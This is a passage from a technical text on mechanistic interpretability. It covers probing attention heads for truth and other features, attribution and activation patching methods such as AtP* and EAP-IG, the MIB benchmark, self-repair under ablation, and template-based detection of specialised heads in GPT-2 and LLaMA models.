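High probe accuracy at layer 11 therefore doesn't show that the computation happens there. The layer where accuracy first rises is a better clue, if the probe has picked up the intended feature. Probing individual heads' outputs also helps, because each output contains only what that head wrote. But a head may just be moving information that an earlier component computed. For example, a probe for the name would be accurate on the outputs of the IOI name movers, although these heads only copy the name from an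 earlier position.

### One probe for every head

The best-known head-level sweep is by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers, giving 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. For each of the 1,024 heads, they trained a logistic probe on $z$ at the last token of the answer, using four fifths of the pairs and keeping the rest for validation.

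Many heads in every layer did no better than chance. The best, head 18 of layer 14, reached 83.3%. A single probe on the joined outputs of all the heads reached only 84.4%, so most of what the other heads carried must have been redundant for this purpose.

Two details of the set-up make these numbers look a little better than they are. Li and colleagues describe a random split, apparently over question-answer pairs. Since each question has about seven pairs, nearly every validation question would then also appear in the training set with other answers. They also give 50% as the baseline, but questions average 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones, so a probe that always predicted "false" would score about 56%.

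Li and colleagues then used the map to change the model. They ranked heads by validation accuracy, took the top 48, and shifted each one's activation while the model generated its answers:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma_\theta\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's truth direction scaled to unit length, $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The paper compared several directions, tuning $\alpha$ separately for each. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always declining to answer.

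| Direction of the shift | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| No shift | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Logistic probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of class means | 42.3% |

The choice of heads mattered too. Shifting all heads gave 35.4%, and shifting the same number of individual entries, chosen by the size of their probe weights, gave 39.2%. This is decent evidence that concentrating the change on a few heads helps. It is weaker evidence that probe accuracy is a good way to choose those heads, because the comparison didn't include 48 random heads or heads chosen by their causal effect.

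Later researchers seem to have used the method more than they have tested it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites the head sweep as a precedent for choosing a layer by probe score. Marks and Tegmark point out that, unlike earlier work, they tested their interventions on unfamiliar kinds of input. This is a little unfair to Li and colleagues, who applied their shift unchanged to three other benchmarks and saw gains of 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. But those gains don't show whether the 48 heads were special, and no published test seems to do so.

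### The truth probes and their rerun

Marks and Tegmark's results support the preference for class means. They trained probes on Llama 2 models, then added or subtracted each probe's direction while the model judged whether statements about Spanish words were true. An effect of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. The results below are for the 13-billion-parameter model.

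| Training statements | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The probes in the last row learned only to separate likely from unlikely text and were poor at classifying truth in general, yet their mass-mean direction had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest that truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, but they list this result among those they can't explain.

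Bayat Makou and colleagues reran part of this study in MURANO. For the mass-mean probe trained on cities and their negations, they got effects of 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. They also compared the original and rerun classification accuracies for each combination of two kinds of probe, two training sets and six test sets. The largest of the 24 differences was 10.53 percentage points.

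The intervention reproduced closely, but at least one of the accuracies did not. A gap of that size would matter a great deal for a ranking of heads, where a few points can separate the 10th from the 100th, though it has little effect on the claim that the model represents truth linearly. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test how much the results vary with other samples or settings, so it is hard to tell how typical the gap is.

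### Packages, and probes that choose their own tokens

Two small Python packages automate the sweep over layers. In *lmprobe* (version 0.10.3), the `sweep_layers` function trains a separate probe for each layer of the residual stream. The package offers logistic, ridge and mass-mean probes, among others, and caches activations. Setting `layers="all"` instead joins all layers into one long vector for a single probe. The package also includes baselines, such as classifiers that see only the prompt's words or its length. If one of these does as well as the probe, the map shows little about the model.

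*probelab* (version 0.1.0) also trains one probe per layer. It can then re-rank the layers by removing each probe's direction from the model and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. According to its documentation, high probe accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to matter causally. The results from the object-counting vision transformer suggest that high accuracy may not be necessary either.

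Both packages are built around the residual stream. MURANO can record each head separately, and its probing step runs cross-validated logistic regression by default. The batched code above is another option for probing heads.

All of these probes need one vector per prompt, so someone has to pick a token or average over all of them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released attention probes, which learn where to look. For a probe with $K$ heads of its own (unrelated to the model's heads), the weight on token $t$ and the final score are

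$$a_{t,k} = \frac{e^{\,q_k \cdot x_t + b_k t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\,q_k \cdot x_s + b_k s}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t} a_{t,k}\,(v_k \cdot x_t)$$

The probe learns $q_k$, $v_k$ and the position term $b_k$. It averages over all tokens when $q_k$ and $b_k$ are zero, and uses only the last token when $b_k$ is very large.

EleutherAI tested attention probes on two small Gemma models. On one collection of text-classification datasets, averaging across tokens beat reading the last token. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging, while those with one head had mixed results. On a second collection, reading the last token beat averaging, and attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. An attention probe can represent a last-token probe, so the extra freedom probably made the right solution harder to learn. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes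 roughly match whichever simple method suits the dataset. They are useful when it is unclear which token to read, but they have more parameters and no closed-form solution, which makes them awkward for a sweep over a thousand heads.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe is itself a trained model. If an activation still identifies the word it came from, a flexible enough probe can memorize the label for each word, even if the language model never computed those labels. High accuracy would then reflect the probe's capacity.

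Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

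$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. The table shows percentages for its two context-dependent layers.

| Layer and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 1, MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Layer 2, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

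The MLP probe predicted real tags no better than the linear probe but was far better at memorising random ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. The comparison between layers is more relevant to a sweep, because layer 1 gave higher accuracy but layer 2 gave higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang think that word identity is easier to read in layer 1, so probes there can rely on it more. A map based on accuracy alone could therefore favour layer 1 for the wrong reason.

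The random labels must be assigned to something that recurs. If each statement about a city gets its own random label, every probe scores 50% on new statements and the control is uninformative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to current models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. Selectivity, measured by AUROC against the shuffled labels, was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers, averaging 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

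*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on the control task's random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, so it looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. Instead of accuracy, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorising the tags of thousands of words takes many bits, so this measure penalises memorisation without a separate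 control task.

Control tasks are still worth running in a sweep because they take little extra compute when the ridge code reuses its tables. But a probe with high selectivity may be detecting something that is only correlated with the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property itself. For example, "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and a probe that detects the association will separate true from false statements about cities. It would fail on random labels and so have high selectivity, even though it doesn't detect truth. Selectivity also doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe reads.

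### The same probes on changed data

Testing on a different kind of data can reveal that a probe has learned a feature correlated with the intended one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

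On new plain statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. The failure on negated statements suggests that the early layers hold something more superficial than truth, although the results on plain statements alone would have suggested that the model represents truth from layer 4.

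Poulis and colleagues also compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, and the stable one about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. Truth directions for arithmetic appeared much later in the model than those for simple facts, so no single layer suited every task.

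Some changes in the data harm probes more than others. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes were largely unaffected by a change of register. Negation made them fail, and so did a change of dataset, even when both datasets consisted of exam questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports trouble with long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

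A head whose probe scores badly on new data may still carry the label. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. A probe trained on one dataset often failed on another, especially when the answers were long. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset could still do well on each one, so the information was there in a different form.

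Some probes still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a probe once to detect when a model had mixed up facts in its prompt, then tested it with new vocabulary, new distracting text and more interference. The probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models under each change, by 0.100 on average.

A head sweep can include this kind of test with little extra work by fitting each probe on plain statements and scoring it on both plain and negated ones. A head that scores 0.95 on plain statements and 0.05 on negated ones is probably tracking association. Training a probe on both kinds makes it harder for the probe to rely on association, and Marks and Tegmark found that it improved accuracy on other datasets, mainly on other negated statements.

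## Scoring heads by their contribution to the output

A probe can be accurate on a head whose output no later part of the model uses. Attribution scores instead estimate how much each head changes the model's output, which in the IOI task is the logit difference. The number of forward passes they need ranges from one for the whole model to one for every head. The scores also differ in which effects they include, because a head can change the logits directly or by changing what later heads and MLPs do.

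### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution estimates how much the vector $o_h$ that a head writes at the last position would raise "Mary" over "John" if no later component read it. It is the score computed earlier from $u'$, the folded difference between the two names' unembedding rows:

$$\text{DLA}_h = \frac{u' \cdot o_h}{\sigma}$$

The normalisation scale $\sigma$ stays at its value in that run. The formula also works for MLPs and the embedding. These scores and the biases add up to the model's logit difference, so a gap between the sum and the logit difference points to a mistake. MURANO reports this gap with its version of the score.

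A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its score splits the same way. Ferrando and colleagues give the share that comes from each token $j$, which in the notation above is

$$\frac{A_{nj}}{\sigma}\; u' \cdot (W_O^h\, v_j)$$

with $n$ the last position. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary", and full attention there would add 5 to the logit difference, that token accounts for 4.

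The score leaves out any effect a head has through later layers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a component at any position but the last has no direct effect, because the logits depend only on the final vector at the last position. A head that detects the second "John" and records the repetition there therefore scores zero. The S-inhibition heads do write at the last position, but their main known role is to redirect the name movers' attention, which direct logit attribution doesn't count either.

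### Activation patching

Activation patching counts every route. Let $D(x)$ be the logit difference on the clean sentence $x$, and let $z_h$ and $z_h'$ be a head's activations on the clean and corrupted sentences. The score is

$$I_h = D(x \mid z_h \leftarrow z_h') - D(x)$$

A negative value means the head was helping. All later components recompute their outputs after the change, so $I_h$ is the head's total effect.

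Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the right answer returns. The two can give opposite results. Suppose a model gets the answer right if either of two heads works. Corrupting one head changes nothing, but restoring one recovers the answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one makes the answer wrong, while restoring one alone does nothing. A sweep that uses only one method would miss both heads in one of these two cases.

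Averaging over prompts can also hide a head's effect. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that mattered only for one name. The average effect of these components is close to zero over a dataset with many names.

#### Path patching

A total effect doesn't reveal which later component carried it. Path patching changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. To test the route from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9, the software takes three steps:

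1. It runs both sentences and stores every head's output.
2. It reruns the clean sentence with head 8.6's corrupted output and all other heads frozen at their clean outputs, and records the query that head 9.9 forms.
3. It runs the clean sentence once more, replaces only that query, and measures the logit difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used this method to get the mixed S-inhibition results mentioned earlier. Patching through the query changed the logit difference by −28.9% of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores for head 9.9, −22.8% for head 10.0 and +4.9% for head 9.6. Patching through the values made no measurable difference. The S-inhibition heads therefore help determine where two of the three name movers attend, but not what they copy from there.

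### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, avoids a separate pass for each head by estimating all the scores in two forward passes and one backward pass. It treats the logit difference as a linear function of each activation near its clean value:

$$D(x \mid z_h \leftarrow z_h') \approx D(x) + (z_h' - z_h) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_h}$$

Subtracting $D(x)$ gives the estimate

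$$\hat{I}_h = (z_h' - z_h) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_h}$$

The two forward passes give $z_h$ and $z_h'$ for every head. The backward pass gives every gradient, because backpropagation must compute the gradients of later activations before those of earlier ones. The code below scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the last position, using the HookedTransformer model and the `corrupted` cache from the earlier patching loop.

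```python
names = [f"blocks.{l}.attn.hook_z" for l in range(12)]
clean = {}
def keep(z, hook):
    clean[hook.name] = z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    clean_prompt, fwd_hooks=[(n, keep) for n in names])
diff = logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]
grads = torch.autograd.grad(diff, [clean[n] for n in names])

grid = torch.stack([                     # [layer, head]
    ((corrupted[n] - clean[n]) * g)[0, -1].sum(-1).detach()
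    for n, g in zip(names, grads)])
```

The earlier loop stored the logit difference after each patch, while this grid holds the estimated change.

The three passes of attribution patching produce a ranking of heads. To find a circuit, someone still has to choose a cutoff and test whether the selected heads can do the task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, overstates this by describing attribution patching as finding a circuit in the three passes alone.

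#### A good estimate and a bad one

Consider a head that divides its attention between "Mary" and "John". With two tokens, the softmax depends only on the difference $s$ between their attention scores, and the weight on "Mary" is $A = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose full attention to "Mary" adds 2 to the logit difference and full attention to "John" subtracts 2. Then

$$D = 2A - 2(1-A) = 4A - 2, \qquad \frac{dD}{ds} = 4A(1-A)$$

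The table compares the linear estimate with the true change for three pairs of sentences.

| Clean $s$ | Corrupted $s$ | True change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| 8 | 0 | −2.00 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 8 | +2.00 | +8.00 |

In the first row, the clean attention is 0.62 and the gradient is 0.94, so the estimate is close. In the second row, the head puts 99.97% of its attention on "Mary". The softmax is saturated, so a small change in $s$ barely moves the attention, and the gradient is only 0.0013. Moving $s$ to 0 halves the attention, but the estimate uses the gradient at the clean point and is nearly 200 times too small.

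Swapping the two sentences, as in the third row, makes the estimate four times too large. The method can therefore miss important components and exaggerate others.

Saturation seems to occur in practice. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching on Pythia-12B, using a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China. Attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low, and patching many of these changed the attention weights a lot.

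### AtP\* and its two repairs

AtP\*, an improved method from Kramár and colleagues, handles saturation by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear estimate only for what comes after it. For a query, the software computes new attention weights from the corrupted query and the clean keys, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the saturated example, the attention falls by 0.4997 and the gradient is 4, so the estimate is −2.00, which is correct. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

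The repair applies only when the component being scored is a query or key. For example, the effect of S-inhibition head 8.6's output passes through the softmax of head 9.9, where the estimate still uses a gradient. A researcher who suspects such a route can also score the query of head 9.9.

The second failure that Kramár and colleagues identify is cancellation. Suppose corrupting a head changes the logit difference by −1.00 directly and by +0.90 through a later layer, for a total of −0.10. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too high, at +0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, a tenth of the true value.

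AtP\* reduces this problem with GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer $\ell$, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, and combines the $L$ estimates:

$$\hat{c}_h = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_h^{(\ell)}\big|$$

In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of −1.00. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives −0.01. The combined score is $(1.00 + 0 + 10 \times 0.01)/11 = 0.10$. The exact match with the true size is a coincidence, but the head no longer disappears from the ranking. But GradDrop discards the sign, so it can't distinguish name movers from negative name movers. Its extra backward passes also require a lot of computation for deep models, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves that computation.

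#### Checking the estimates with real patches

Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching mainly as a filter. The software estimates a score for every component, ranks the components by the size of their scores and then patches the top ones exactly. For Llama 3.1 70B, patching the top 100 heads would take 103 passes per prompt in total instead of 5,122. Exact patching removes any exaggerated scores from the shortlist, but it can't recover a head that was left off the list.

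Patching random subsets of everything outside the shortlist can reveal missed components. For each component, this method compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the size of any missed effect. The comparison assumes that the effects of several components roughly add up, but backup heads can violate this assumption.

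On Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer forward passes than the other approximations tested, and AtP\* usually improved on it. For attention components averaged over many prompts, the AtP\* paper recommends the softmax repair without GradDrop, because cancellation tends to affect particular prompts and averaging dilutes it. The paper expresses less confidence about whole layers, where a larger change makes a linear estimate less reliable.

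The evaluations measured how well the methods ranked components. They did not measure how closely the estimates matched the size of the true effects, or how many components' effects were overestimated, so a head's score is only an estimate of its effect until it is verified. For GPT-2 small, exact patching takes so little compute that there is little reason to use estimates.

### Edge attribution patching and integrated gradients

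Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections instead of components. Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, replacing only what component $u$ contributes to component $v$ changes $v$'s input $x_v$ by $o_u' - o_u$. The linear estimate for that edge is

$$\hat{I}_{u \to v} = (o_u' - o_u) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_v}$$

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. EAP scores them all with the same three passes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, removed the lowest-scoring edges and compared the rest with known circuits. On average across their tasks, EAP recovered the circuits better than earlier automated methods, which search with exact patches.

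By the chain rule, a head's attribution score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, so positive and negative edges can cancel. For example, a head whose edges to two name movers score 0.8 and −0.7 has a score of only 0.1.

EAP has the same trouble with flat regions as attribution patching. Its successor, EAP-IG, comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) and borrows integrated gradients, an older method for attributing predictions to inputs. It blends the clean input embeddings $e$ with the corrupted ones $e'$ in several proportions and averages the gradients:

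$$\hat{I}_{u \to v} = (o_u' - o_u) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial D\big(e' + \tfrac{i}{T}(e - e')\big)}{\partial x_v}$$

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses five steps and computes gradients at the middle of each interval, at $(i-0.5)/T$, instead of at its end. This takes no extra computation, and the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

This can matter a lot in the saturated example. Suppose $s$ moves evenly from 0 to 8 as the input changes from corrupted to clean.

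| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean input | −0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps, ends of intervals | −1.20 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps, midpoints | −2.00 |
| Exact patching | −2.00 |

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a different repair, a second-order correction. In this example, the ordinary second-order Taylor term at the clean input adds only −0.04, too little to correct the estimate, because the saturated softmax has almost no curvature there either. A correction for saturation needs information from somewhere other than the clean input.

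EAP-IG blends the inputs, which changes every component at once, so it measures a head's gradient while the rest of the model is also partly corrupted. Another version blends one layer's activations at a time and keeps the earlier layers fixed, which is closer to an ordinary patch. But with five steps, this version needs 160 gradient evaluations for a 32-layer model, while EAP-IG needs five.

EAP-IG also works with measures that EAP cannot use, such as the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions over the whole vocabulary and the clean ones. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the clean input, so its gradient there is zero and every EAP score would be zero too. At blended inputs the gradient is not zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that researchers often judge a circuit by the same divergence, so EAP-IG with KL divergence optimises what they later measure. EAP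 and both versions of EAP-IG still need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one token by token, which is easy to write for IOI but hard for most ordinary text.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare these methods on four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and ARC, a set of school science questions. Each method ranks the model's edges or components. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and replaces the rest with activations from a counterfactual input. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

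$$f(C) = \frac{D(C) - D(\varnothing)}{D(M) - D(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Here $D$ is the logit of the clean input's answer minus that of the counterfactual's answer.

Suppose the full model scores 3 and the empty circuit scores −3. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might score 4.2, which gives $f = 1.2$. Whether a value above 1 is good depends on the purpose. The benchmark's first measure, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve, so a higher $f$ improves it. The second, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better and any departure from the full model's score increases it.

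The table gives CMD for some of the tasks. The last column gives the AUROC for telling the edges of a known IOI circuit from the other edges in a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit. Higher AUROC is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | IOI, Llama 3.1 | ARC easy, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
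| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

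Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average, but it does not consistently beat plain EAP. Across the 11 combinations of task and model, its CMD was lower than plain EAP's in four, higher in three and the same to two decimals in four. The only large gain was on IOI in Qwen 2.5.

Exact edge patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, given that EAP is meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that it measures the effect of patching each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when the benchmark replaces thousands of edges together. Estimating the effect of each patch accurately is therefore not enough to identify a good circuit.

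The poor results for whole components are weak evidence against head sweeps, because the benchmark counts each included component as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of heads uses up its allowance quickly. It is therefore hard to tell from the CMD scores whether the heads were ranked accurately. The AUROC against the known circuit is a little more informative, and integrated gradients raised it from 0.30, which is worse than random, to 0.62. The comparison doesn't include AtP\*.

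The tool from Tufanov and colleagues uses information flow routes, a method that traces back from the output and keeps the connections where a component's output closely resembles the vector it feeds into. The method needs no patching or corrupted prompt, and Tufanov and colleagues report that it is about 100 times faster than typical patching methods. On the benchmark, it usually beat random scores but did worse than them on 3 of the 11 combinations, including IOI in Llama 3.1.

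Researchers have since submitted other methods to the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

Scoring whole heads is still common. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching with integrated gradients to study how protein language models recognise repeated sequences. Because such searches vary between runs, they kept only the heads selected consistently, 149 of 1,152 in the larger model. The scores didn't show what these heads did, so the researchers measured properties such as where each head attends and grouped the heads accordingly. Of the 149 heads, 99 attended mainly to fixed distances along the sequence, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and only a few matched up the two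 copies of a repeat.

### Self-repair

Every patching score depends on how the rest of the model responds to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers and found that another layer compensated. They also found late MLPs that lower the score of the most likely next token. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would be expected to encourage a network to develop backups.

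Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_h$$

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The head's direct attribution of 0.5 and its patching score of −0.2 are both correct. Attribution patching is meant to estimate the patching score, because its gradient also passes through the later components that respond to the change.

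Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair, as did heads in several other model families. The amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and its prediction was better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from components that were cancelling some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this. In LLaMA-7B, the most active repairing neuron restored at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved varied between prompts.

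Another part comes from the final normalisation, which direct logit attribution holds fixed. Ablating a head usually makes the final vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller scale, which enlarges everything that is left. With scales $S$ before and $S'$ after, and no other component responding,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_h$$

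If a logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the scale shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, without any compensation from other heads or neurons. The first term is proportional to the quantity being measured, so for a logit difference of 3.5 it would be only 0.07. This is another reason to prefer logit differences to single logits in a sweep.

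Rushing and Nanda put the normalisation's contribution at around 30%, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. They call the figure a rough indication. How often the scale shrinks also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on all of the tokens they examined under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. They suggest either freezing the normalisation during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation.

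Rushing and Nanda's results also bear on whether the backup name movers in IOI are really dormant spares. On more general text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also start copying in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job and that the first one to do it removes the signal that it still needs doing. They call this speculative and give evidence against it. For instance, heads that continue repeated text don't seem to have such replacements.

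Self-repair is a fairly minor concern in circuit searches because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so a head that loses half of its score to repair will often still rank near the top. The risk is greater for borderline heads, and for narrow tasks where the repair is complete.

### The name movers in MURANO

IOI in GPT-2 small seems to be one of those tasks. The three name movers had the highest scores in Bayat Makou and colleagues' patching sweep, yet mean-ablating all three together raised the logit difference by about 1%.

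On these prompts, the average logit difference doesn't depend on the three heads if the rest of the model can adjust to their ablation. This is evidence that the heads aren't necessary, at least under mean ablation. However, the logit difference may have fallen sharply on some prompts and risen on others, leaving the average unchanged. The model may also need a larger set of heads that includes the name movers, as suggested by Gong and colleagues' joint removal of name movers and backups, described earlier.

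The ablation doesn't show that the name movers are inactive in a normal run. Other measurements are consistent with these heads copying the name. From the last position, the three heads put an average of 0.812, 0.742 and 0.460 of their attention on the correct name. In a separate test of the heads' output when given a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 96 to 100% of cases. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that this shows a tendency to copy, not that a head copied the answer in the original run.

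The sweep froze the other attention heads but not the MLPs, so a head's score includes whatever later MLPs did with its output. Part of a name mover's effect could come from an MLP that amplifies the name, and a head that writes nothing useful to the logits could still score highly through an MLP. Freezing the MLPs and the final normalisation as well would leave only the head's direct effect on the logits.

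The frozen heads may not fully explain why the sweep and the ablation disagree. The sweep replaced one head's output at a time with its output on corrupted sentences, while the ablation replaced the outputs of three heads with averages. Repeating the mean ablation with the other heads frozen would separate these explanations. If the logit difference then fell sharply, other heads must have been compensating. Comparing their direct attributions before and after an unfrozen ablation would identify which ones.

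## Automated searches for specialised heads

Attribution scores rank heads by their effect on the output, but they don't show what each head does. Wang and colleagues chose labels such as "name mover" by studying heads individually. Software can label every head in a model at once, usually by comparing each head's attention pattern with a template. Other programs look for the connections that a task depends on and leave the labelling to the researcher.

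### Matching attention patterns to a template

A template is a table the size of an attention pattern, with a 1 wherever a given type of head should attend and a 0 elsewhere. The `transformer_lens.head_detector` module in TransformerLens has three built-in templates. Let $t_i$ be the token at position $i$, and let $D_{ij}$ be the template's entry for attention from position $i$ to position $j$.

| Type of head | $D_{ij} = 1$ when |
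|---|---|
| Previous-token | $j = i-1$ |
| Duplicate-token | $t_j = t_i$ and $j < i$ |
| Induction | $t_{j-1} = t_i$ and $j \le i$ |

In the IOI sentence, an induction head would attend from the second "John" to "went", the word that followed the first "John", and predict "went" again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributes this to two heads in different layers. A previous-token head records at "went" that "John" came just before it, and the induction head uses that record to locate "went".

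The detector's default score is the share of a head's attention that falls where the template has a 1:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,D_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}$$

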